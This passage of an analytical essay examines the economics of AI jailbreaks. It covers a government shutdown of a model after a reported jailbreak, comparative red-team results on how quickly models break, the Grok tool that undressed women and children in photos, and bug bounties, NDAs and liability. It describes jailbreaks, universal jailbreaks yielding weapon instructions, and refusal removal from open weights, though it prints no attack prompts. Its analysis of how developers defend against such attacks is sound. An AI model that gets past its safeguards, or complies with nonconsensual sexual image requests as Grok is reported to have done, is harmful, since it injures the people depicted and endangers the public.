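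In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system, modeled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, so the main developers may be converging on a common method. A common method would reduce confusion like June's, but it wouldn't satisfy critics who want someone other than the developers to do the grading.

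### What other developers could learn from it

The shutdown was an expensive penalty. Anthropic lost its flagship product three days after launch, and politicians in France and Britain began warning their countries not to depend on American AI. But a penalty gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards only if better safeguards make the penalty less likely. The value of an improvement is roughly

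(p₀ − p₁) × L

where L is the cost of a shutdown, p₀ is its probability without the improvement, and p₁ is its probability with it. Suppose that a shutdown would cost $300 million. If stronger safeguards cut its probability from 10 percent to 5 percent, they are worth $15 million to the developer on this ground alone. If the government would act on any jailbreak, however minor, the probability hardly changes and they are worth almost nothing, even though the penalty is just as large.

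The events of that summer suggest that penalties had little to do with how strong a model's safeguards were. Fable 5 was among the best-defended models available, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were each jailbroken for less than $300 in FAR.AI's tests, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, after the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for it.

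*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The institute had also found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before the launch, when OpenAI could still work on fixes, while Amazon's researchers found theirs in a product the public was already using.

An administration official gave Axios another reason for treating Anthropic differently, which was that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. Treating more capable models differently is sensible, because a narrow jailbreak of a very capable model can do more harm than a universal jailbreak of a weak one. But the reason is less convincing in this case, since much weaker models could apparently reproduce what Amazon found.

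The lesson for developers also depends on whose account of 12 June is right. If Sacks is right, the government punished Anthropic for refusing to act, and other companies have a strong reason to take reports seriously and fix jailbreaks quickly. If Anthropic is right, it had 90 minutes to respond to a threat that nobody would describe, and better engineering would not have helped. Other companies might then decide that good relations with the White House matter more than good safeguards. One person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

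The episode might also discourage developers from being open with the government about their models, according to Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Anthropic, at least in public, became more open. It promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for the government's own tests. It also opened a reporting programme for outside researchers and called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

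The easiest way for a developer to avoid a shutdown like Fable 5's is to block more requests. Stamos said the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research", and Moussouris warned that every American developer was now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards. OpenAI's much stricter cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 fit that warning, though OpenAI may have wanted them anyway for a more capable model. The pressure doesn't seem to have lasted, since Anthropic loosened its cyber safeguards in September.

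## Do developers leave jailbreaks open on purpose?

Anthropic took less than three weeks to block the technique that Amazon reported, but its flagship product was offline until it did. Other jailbreaks have lasted for years, with much less pressure to fix them. The reasons a jailbreak stays open may differ between companies, or between topics at the same company.

### What each explanation predicts

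Suppose that closing a gap would prevent harm worth H and would cost C, counting engineers' time, computing and lost customers. The fix is worth making if H is greater than C. But the developer gains from it only if

s × H > C

where s is the share of the harm that comes back to the developer through fines, lawsuits or lost business. If H is $10 million and C is $1 million, the fix is clearly worthwhile, but a developer that bears less than a tenth of the harm saves money by not making it.

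Four explanations fit this picture, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Why the gap stays open | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate gain | The gap attracts users or revenue, which raises C | The developer knows about the gap, could close it, and acts only when someone forces it to |
| Indifference | The developer bears little of the harm, so it hardly looks | Old public jailbreaks keep working, and cheap fixes go unused |
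| Selective investment | The developer acts only where H or s is large | A few subjects and models have strong protection, and the rest have little |
| Failed effort | No affordable fix works | Jailbreaks persist even where the developer has tried hard |

Indifference and selective investment overlap, since a company that guards against jailbreaks on only a few subjects is more or less indifferent to the others. The difference shows in the most dangerous subjects, which an indifferent company would neglect too.

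### Five hours, thirty minutes and ten minutes

The UK AI Security Institute provides the best comparison because the same team of experts attacked many systems. The team took about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to get it to comply with other harmful requests. Davies also compares the latest models from different developers, and some took about five hours to jailbreak while others took about thirty minutes.

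Failed effort alone can't easily explain the thirtyfold difference within one model, since the same company built all of its safeguards. Davies attributes the difference to companies' "dedicated investment" in a narrow set of requests. The institute adds that some kinds of misuse resemble fewer legitimate uses. Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a virus deadlier, so a developer can block such questions firmly without annoying many customers, but programmers and novelists often ask about hacking or violence. Some of the difference would therefore probably remain even if a company put equal effort into every subject.

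That reason doesn't explain the tenfold difference between developers. The institute compared two companies' models on biological misuse alone, so both companies had the same legitimate users to protect. The institute says such differences usually come from how much effort and resources a company puts into its defences, and which systems it chooses to give its most advanced safeguards. So a company may already have a strong safeguard and not use it on every model.

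OpenAI made a choice like this with GPT-5.6. It put its new activation classifiers on Sol and Terra but didn't list them among the safeguards for Luna, the cheapest of the three models. OpenAI says it adapted the safeguards to what each model can do, which is sensible if Luna is much less capable, but it placed all three in its "High" risk category for both cybersecurity and biology.

The institute doesn't name the developers or give their budgets in these comparisons, and the times come from a handful of models. The institute can see that one company's safeguards are much better than another's, but outsiders can't check how much each company spent on its safeguards.

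For biology, at least, companies seem to be responding to the possible harm, or to governments that worry about it, more than to bad publicity. Davies describes models that resist biological misuse for hours but produce toxic text almost at once. If companies cared mostly about embarrassment, they would protect best against the answers people like to post online, such as insults.

### What the leading companies spend

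OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used 700,000 hours of computing, equivalent to running about 80 Nvidia A100 processors nonstop for a year. The company says that when people report jailbreaks, it reproduces them, adds a fix and tests again. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards, but it hasn't said how many it started with.

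A company that didn't care about jailbreaks, or wanted to keep them, would be unlikely to do this. The UK institute still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing. In cybersecurity, then, OpenAI's record is at least partly the result of trying to close jailbreaks and failing.

The timing of the work fits selective investment. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in February 2026 without a classifier to block cyberattacks, and moved staff to the problem only when it was about to release a model that was exceptionally good at carrying them out. The day after Fable 5 launched, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model. Anthropic was evidently willing to annoy many customers to prevent misuse of one dangerous subject.

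Both companies openly accept failures in other areas. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 don't cover cheating in games, solving CAPTCHAs, or scams that don't use malware. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of these uses and that it doesn't consider others harmful. It also doesn't try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt, which it publishes anyway. It plans to use its severity scale to decide how urgently to respond to each new jailbreak, and it promises to start preliminary fixes immediately only for the most severe class.

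OpenAI made a similar judgement before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. It sampled real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the last answer in each, and used another program to label the answers that broke its rules. It predicted that, without the outer safeguards, forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05 percent of answers to 0.07 percent, or 200 more per million. The rise may be partly chance, because OpenAI compared several categories at once with a fairly loose statistical test. OpenAI decided the rate was still low enough and released the model.

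These answers came from a sample of ordinary conversations, so they don't directly measure jailbreaks. But OpenAI evidently doesn't delay a launch for every known weakness. That isn't surprising, since users would wait a long time for a small improvement, and engineers would spend time on minor problems that they could spend on serious ones.

Developers seem to decide where to put their effort based on their commercial interests as well as the danger to the public. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic defended the limits on AI development described earlier partly by saying that the limits avoided "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

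### Developers that did less

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the three answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The American comparison models answered 8 percent.

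The announcement wasn't neutral. The US commerce secretary used it to declare that "American AI dominates", and the evaluation responded to a government plan that asked for comparisons with Chinese models. The comparison also has a technical problem. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers. CAISI therefore didn't test any filters that DeepSeek may run on its own service, so part of the gap may come from comparing a model alone with a complete commercial product. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an attacker can also run them without filters.

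The jailbreak was already in common use, so the result looks more like indifference than failed effort. By contrast, a developer would deserve little blame for missing an attack that took experts seven hours to invent.

DeepSeek had time to improve before releasing its next major model, V4-Pro, but in May 2026 *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a publicly known jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked on it. In separate tests by Neo Research, described in The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, a well-known, three-year-old jailbreak also worked on V4-Pro, but not on two other Chinese models, Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6.

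Running old jailbreaks against each new model before release takes little time and would almost certainly have caught these. DeepSeek may not have run this check, or it may have run it and decided that the results didn't matter, and either would count as indifference. Qwen and Kimi did better, so it is hard to blame DeepSeek's results on anything that Chinese developers have in common, such as their laws or their limited access to advanced chips.

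A fourth Chinese model, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, had more mixed results. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers sent it 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

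The ten tasks had no openly malicious wording, so GLM-5.2's help with them looks more like a policy gap than a jailbreak. Z.ai seems to have trained the model to refuse people who sound like criminals, which stops those careless enough to reveal their intent.

Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, so a company doesn't need a huge budget to resist public jailbreaks. OpenAI's whole automated search for GPT-5.6 would have cost a little over 1 percent of that revenue, by the rough estimate in an earlier section. A small company would have more trouble finding skilled staff to run such a search and act on the results than paying for it.

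Wealth doesn't guarantee strong safeguards either. FAR.AI's automated search cheaply broke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google could easily afford to do what Anthropic and OpenAI do. FAR.AI tested all four models on the same dangerous subjects, so the need to allow legitimate uses can't explain much of the difference. The most likely reason is that Google and xAI gave the work a lower priority, although they may have tried and done it badly.

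### Publishing the weights

DeepSeek and Z.ai chose to publish their models' weights. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and the developer can't patch their copies. According to a summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are about fifteen times easier to break than closed ones.

Being unable to fix a model later can matter more than its initial weakness. Suppose a jailbreak does $10,000 of harm a day. If the developer of a closed model fixes it in 20 days, the harm totals $200,000, compared with $7.3 million if the weights are public and attackers use them for two years. The real difference would be smaller if attackers soon moved on to newer models or could already get the same help elsewhere. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could already pay to use. However, Anthropic can close the accounts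 of people who misuse Claude.

A developer knows all this when it publishes a model, so it is deliberately giving up the chance to fix the model later. That doesn't mean it wants jailbreaks. Open models have benefits, and most of the research described earlier on how refusals work inside a model depended on them. Meta can't recall the copies of Llama 2 from which Arditi and colleagues removed the refusals, but they couldn't have done the study without such copies.

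Developers also gain from publishing their models' weights. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms rose nearly 1,000 percent between January and autumn 2025. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private, it would have had better control over misuse and probably far fewer users. This partly fits the idea that developers leave jailbreaks open on purpose for gain, since the company accepted a permanent weakness in return for popularity. But users presumably wanted a capable model they could download for free, not the weakness itself. OpenAI has also published weights for its gpt-oss models, so the practice isn't limited to companies with weak safeguards.

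A developer that wants to publish weights responsibly has few options. The most promising is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The UK institute says it is still unclear how precise and effective this is in practice. Z.ai probably didn't filter its data very strictly, since GLM-5.2 gave more detailed answers to sensitive biology questions than American models did. However, CAISI didn't check whether the details were correct.

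### Whether most jailbreaks matter

In *Jailbreaking*, an article written when models were weaker than they are now, Van hamme writes, "Companies do not care about jailbreaking, and we cannot (entirely) disagree!" He argues that a criminal will take the easiest route. Searching for a clever prompt is slow, and the developer may soon block it. It is easier to download an open model with the refusals already removed, and keep it forever. He adds that a jailbroken model mostly told people things they could find in textbooks or online. On this view, companies were right to treat jailbreaks as a minor problem, and researchers broke chatbots because it was fun and got into the newspapers.

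Van hamme expected the low stakes to be temporary, and in biology they have already begun to rise. The UK institute asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan as those who had only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 percent of the AI group would have succeeded (range 41 to 66 percent). Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory, but the result undermines the idea that a model adds nothing to a search engine.

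The point about open models still holds, except for new abilities in the months before open models catch up.

Most other jailbreaks probably do little harm, as the sceptics say. Anthropic says that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to the end of June was minor. If someone tricks a model into helping with a video game cheat, it hardly affects anyone but the other players. A company that ignores such cases and works on stopping its models from helping with nerve agents is using its staff well, and the many jailbreaks it leaves unfixed are not evidence of bad motives.

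Extra classifiers for one subject can protect that subject even if the rest of the model is easy to jailbreak. By the institute's timings, jailbreaking one model took ten minutes for other harmful requests but five hours for biological misuse, so the quick methods evidently didn't carry over. This is some reassurance against the concern that minor jailbreaks give attackers practice, and that a trick that works for insults may later work for weapons.

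A stronger objection is that small harms add up. A company that considers each harmful answer separately may decide that none matters much, while millions of them do serious damage. A harm that could never threaten national security can also be serious for the person it happens to.

### Grok's sexualised images

The most serious accusations of deliberate neglect concern Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (since bought by SpaceX and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence). Grok is built into Musk's social network, X, and in December 2025 all X users got tools to generate and edit images. People began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs without their consent, and it often did.

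The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images (Stempel, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of images that sexualised children at 23,000 or more. A separate study of a week of posts that mentioned Grok found that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly.

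At first, users mostly didn't need a jailbreak, because Grok's settings allowed requests made in plain words. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over the resulting sexualised images in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Virginia points to Grok's published instructions, which included "assume good intent" and a note that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that someone is underage. This advice might be harmless in a model that only writes text, because people do call adult women girls, and a strict rule would block many innocent requests. It is much riskier in a tool that edits photographs of real people.

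According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Grok CSAM Enforcement Letter* (2026), xAI first offered image generation in a separate app that put some obstacles in the way of using real photographs. The company then let Grok's account on X make images from such photographs on command, in public. So xAI already knew how to make this harder when it released the less restricted version.

The response to the images fits a deliberate attempt to gain from them better than a failed attempt to stop them. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Musk first reacted by laughing at the images, and that he praised X's user growth while they were spreading. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and other countries began investigations. After that, only paying users could generate or edit images with Grok. Virginia argues that this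 "simply made that generation profitable". The change probably did some good, since people who have given their payment details are easier to trace, but anyone willing to pay could still use the tool.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). Two days later, California's attorney general also opened an investigation, and X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block covered paying users too, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

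This limit by country is the best evidence that the gap was a choice. A company that can turn on a block where the law requires it could also turn it on elsewhere. Virginia adds that most major developers had designed their products so that they couldn't make sexualised images at all, which suggests that a workable safeguard existed before Grok's tool launched.

The block didn't work well even where it applied. Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* (2026) reports that users could still make revealing images two days after the announcement. California's attorney general ordered xAI that day to stop, and gave it five days to confirm the steps it was taking, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. Thirty-five attorneys general, from both Republican and Democratic states,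 signed a joint letter. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* lists some of their demands, including removing the existing images and letting all X users decide whether Grok could edit their content.

Virginia says that the January change didn't cover Grok's separate app and website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. People were openly sharing guides to getting around the new limits. By then SpaceX was preparing to go public and had told investors that the legal risks connected with Grok came to more than €460 million.

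Once Grok had limits, some users turned to jailbreaks. Virginia alleges that people openly traded prompts that got past the limits and that Musk's companies were slow to deal with them. Only this part of the case concerns jailbreaks in the strict sense, and it is harder to judge. A slow response could mean that the companies didn't mind the jailbreaks, or that each fix failed as soon as users changed their wording, which happens to every developer.

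The company denies that it neglected the problem. It calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and says that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". Rankin reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026) that the company also says it acted promptly when people found ways to misuse the tool. It has sued at least three users it accuses of making such images. The suits are some evidence that it now wants the misuse to stop, though by suing, it also blames users for something its own settings allowed.

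### What xAI's former staff and the states allege

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, claims that for Musk's companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". He says they removed standard protections to bring tens of millions of new users to a product that was behind its rivals. If he can prove this, Grok will be a clear case of a developer deliberately weakening safeguards for commercial gain.

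New Mexico, which sued on 1 December 2026, makes a more specific claim about what the company knew. According to Faisal (2026), in *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*, the state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to making such images, sometimes unprompted, and that managers dismissed or ignored the warnings. The timing matters because a warning before the launch would suggest that the company knowingly accepted the risk, while one in January would show only that it was slow to respond. *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the state's announcement doesn't give the dates.

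Accounts from former staff suggest the same. In spring 2025, xAI asked employees who helped shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and other disturbing material, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* in The Washington Post, which obtained a copy. The waiver is weak evidence by itself, because people who train a model to refuse such material may also have to look at it, but some of the staff took it as a sign that the company was changing direction.

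TechCrunch's *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* reports blunter criticism from two people who had left the company. One said that "safety is a dead org at xAI". The other said that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. Both spoke anonymously to The Verge, and people who leave a company are often unhappy with it. If the second person is right, xAI acted partly on Musk's belief and not only for money, and a developer with that belief will leave out safeguards even when it gains nothing by doing so.

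Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has made similar claims under his own name. He sued in June 2026, alleging that the company fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI wasn't prioritizing safety, and that he worried Grok might encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. His weapons concern is closer to what jailbreaks usually involve than the image cases are. But he left in September 2025, before the image tools reached all users, and he stands to gain if the court believes him.

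None of this proves that xAI deliberately left a jailbreak open. No court has yet tested the allegations in the lawsuits, and much of what Virginia and Oregon say comes from news reports. No internal message or document has come to light showing that an xAI manager knew of a particular jailbreak and decided to keep it for profit. The evidence that the company chose permissive settings is much stronger, because it published Grok's instructions and advertised that Grok would answer "spicy" questions that other systems reject.

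This evidence concerns only xAI, so it can't show whether other developers leave jailbreaks open on purpose. The best-documented case of a company knowingly keeping a feature that jailbreakers used is Anthropic's prefilling, which its customers valued.

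## Do reporting schemes, liability and law reward closing the gaps?

A developer that bears little of the harm from a jailbreak may save money by leaving it open. Outsiders can change that incentive by reporting jailbreaks, suing over the resulting harm, or passing laws.

### Who pays when a safeguard fails

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that systems are often insecure because the people who could protect them don't suffer when they fail. One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money or prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually had epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even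 though they spent less on security.

AI developers are more like the British banks, because the victims of a jailbreak are mostly strangers to the company. Jailbreak researcher Rich Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with fixing weapons and planning attacks.

An example with invented figures shows how this affects spending. Without a new safeguard, a model has a 2 percent chance each year of contributing to a disaster that does $1 billion of harm. The safeguard would cut the chance to 1 percent and cost $5 million a year. It saves society

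(0.02 − 0.01) × $1 billion = $10 million

a year on average, so it is well worth building. But if the developer would bear only 30 percent of the harm, the safeguard saves it $3 million a year, and it loses $2 million by building it.

Damage to the developer's reputation and fines from regulators can change the result:

| What a disaster would cost the developer | Yearly value of the safeguard to the developer | Worth $5 million? |
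|---|---:|---|
| 30% of the harm | $3 million | No |
| 30% of the harm and a $1 million fine | $3.01 million | No |
| 30% of the harm and $300 million in lost business | $6 million | Yes |

The fine hardly matters here because it is small and the developer pays it only if the disaster happens. A regulator could instead fine the developer for each year it lacks the safeguard. Any fine above $2 million a year would be enough, provided the developer was certain to be fined.

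Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. If a company worth $10 billion caused $100 billion of harm, its victims could recover at most about a tenth of that, even if a court held the company fully responsible. Reputation is a limited incentive because customers can punish a developer only for failures they hear about. They may never learn which model an attacker used, or that somebody had warned its developer.

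### Where a finder can send a jailbreak

Software companies often run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. The leading AI developers run them too, but they restrict who can report a jailbreak for money, or leave jailbreaks out:

| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Top reward |
|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI, biology | Private programme, by application | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, biology | Private programme, by application | $35,000 |
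| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Open programme for Fable 5 | None |
| Google | Feedback tools in its products | None |
| xAI | An email address | None |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its programme | None |

The two biology programmes pay for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five of its questions without triggering the moderation system. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives participants free access to the model and classifiers they are attacking, and pays according to how detailed and accurate the forbidden answers are.

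Someone who finds a jailbreak on another subject has fewer options. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and points researchers to its private campaigns. Anthropic also excludes them from its ordinary security bounty, but it provides an email address for reporting them. ClawdBytes' *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026) relays one researcher's claim to have received no reply from this address in 94 days. The site is obscure and nobody has confirmed the claim, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats reports in general.

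The case against xAI is better documented. xAI pays up to $20,000 for a critical flaw in its ordinary software but directs jailbreak reports to its safety team's email address. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak there in October 2025. According to his article with Gleave, he attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including some, partly blacked out, in which the model explained how to build a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

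Grok models have since become much better at resisting this kind of jailbreak, so xAI may have read the report and acted on it without telling him. But someone who reports a jailbreak and hears nothing back can't know whether to warn anyone else, and has little reason to report another.

Google's tools don't seem suited to serious reports either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user could mark an answer as unsafe but couldn't describe the method that produced it. Google didn't acknowledge the report or offer a way to follow it up. Google also provided a legal complaint form, with a warning that filling it in didn't guarantee any action.

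### Why most bounties leave jailbreaks out

In the rules of its bug bounty on the platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI explained that safety problems in a model "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Google's reasons are more detailed. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, list three:

- A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact on users is hard to assess.
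- Bounties normally pay the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same.
- A model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, and stopping all of them may be "completely infeasible".

The first reason holds for jailbreaks that produce insults but not for those that help with weapons, because the victims of a chemical attack weren't in the session. The second is a real difficulty, but OpenAI and Anthropic have worked around it by fixing a set of questions in advance and paying only for techniques that get a model to answer them. The third fits the theorems described earlier, but it doesn't show that individual reports are useless. Software companies will never find every flaw in their products either, and they still pay for reports of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that rapid response can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

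Brown and Jaycox also describe why reports are hard to check. A model's answers vary, so a jailbreak may work only about once in a hundred tries. A reviewer who tried it 20 times would have an 82 percent chance of never seeing it work. The reviewer couldn't then tell whether the report was false or the attempts were unlucky, and more tries would take more staff time. A company that paid for every reported jailbreak might therefore spend a lot on checking minor ones. This is a decent argument for limiting a bounty to serious subjects, but not for excluding serious subjects as well.

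Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by the time it launched a separate bounty for them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, so it can evidently afford a programme for jailbreaks. The new bounty still excludes them. Google had said in 2024 that it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, so it saw some value in outside help.

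### Paying for silence

OpenAI and Anthropic make participants in their biology bounties sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's April agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed.

Secrecy is easy to justify while a jailbreak still works, since criminals could use it once it became public, but it's harder to justify forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare the NDAs with older practice in software security, where someone who found a flaw kept quiet for a few months while the company fixed it, but could warn other affected companies in the meantime. They argue that the current terms do more for the developers' reputations than for public safety. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty,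 asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its flaws, especially when payment isn't certain.

Developers do have one reason to keep a fixed jailbreak secret. Fixes often miss close variants, so a full description may help an attacker find one that still works. This is a reason to withhold the exact prompt, but not the fact that someone found a universal jailbreak in May and the company took six weeks to fix it. Customers and governments would learn a lot from that fact, while attackers would learn very little.

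The NDAs may also stop participants from warning other companies. The same technique can work on several developers' models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that neither agreement clearly allows participants to report it to the other developers. By contrast, Anthropic promises people who find ordinary security flaws that it will never restrict them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations, will acknowledge their report within three business days, and won't sue them for good-faith research.

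Anthropic's open programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks is closer to this older model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference between this programme and the biology one comes from outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the open one after the government shut Fable 5 down. The timing supports them, but defenders can use news of a cybersecurity jailbreak to protect their own systems, while few people could do anything useful with a method for getting answers about viruses, so some difference would make sense even without pressure.

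Brown and Jaycox write of Google's bounties that "we buy bugs, not silence". It's a good principle, but Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks, so someone who finds one can choose between reporting to Google unpaid and taking money from another company to stay silent.

### What finders gain from reporting

A researcher who expects to spend 200 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, with a one-in-five chance of winning $50,000, would earn an average of $50 an hour. This is a fair wage for some people but a poor one for a security expert who could earn more from work with guaranteed pay. If better safeguards cut the chance to one in 20, the reward would have to rise to $200,000 to keep the same hourly average. Developers who improve their safeguards may therefore have to keep raising their bounties to keep experts interested.

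Most jailbreaks earn much less. 0DIN, a company that runs its own bounty for flaws in many developers' models, pays $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its weights, according to 0DIN's *Program Scope*. Guardrails are therefore not a very attractive target for someone motivated only by money.

Many finders care more about recognition, which they can get immediately by posting a jailbreak on social media. An NDA prevents this, and may also discourage skilled people from taking part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe mostly critical reactions on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. One reader with relevant interests wrote that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". People with complaints are more likely to comment, so these reactions don't show how many good candidates stayed away.

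Reporting a jailbreak can also be risky, so a cautious person who finds one might reasonably say nothing. Trying to get harmful answers breaks the developers' usage rules, and a company's promise not to sue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks if its security programme excludes them.

In July 2026, the researcher known as Pliny, who has published many jailbreaks, claimed to have a universal technique and decided to withhold it. If the technique works, withholding it kept it from people who would have copied it. But developers can't defend against a technique they haven't seen, and nobody else can check whether it is as powerful as Pliny claimed. A trusted place to send such techniques would let finders get credit without publishing them.

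Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned that a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate, well-paid channel exists. A bounty needs to be open to the people who find jailbreaks, including those without the experience to get into a private programme. It doesn't need to outbid every criminal, since most researchers wouldn't sell to one at any price.

### Liability and the fear of records

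A developer that expects lawsuits has a reason to prevent harm, as the American banks did, but it may also have a reason to avoid written evidence. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and a dated report of the jailbreak would help a great deal by showing that the developer knew about the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence", and suggest that this fear may partly explain why companies leave reports unanswered.

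Nobody has shown that xAI ignored Barton-Cooper's email for this reason, and an overworked safety team could also explain the silence. Ignoring a report is also a poor legal strategy, because the finder keeps a copy and an automated reply shows that the email arrived. If a developer answers and quickly fixes the jailbreak, the record helps its defence. The fear should therefore matter most to a developer that doesn't expect to fix what people report.

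The law could make developers less afraid to analyze jailbreak reports without removing their liability. In American federal courts, a victim generally can't use repairs that a company made after the injury to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. Legislators could give similar protection to a developer's internal analysis of a jailbreak report. They would have to draft it narrowly, or a company could hide proof that it knew about a danger and did nothing.

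The Illinois bill SB 3444 took a broader approach, seeking to limit liability itself for mass harm traceable to leading AI models. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start, and its spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI backed away from the bill after a public backlash.

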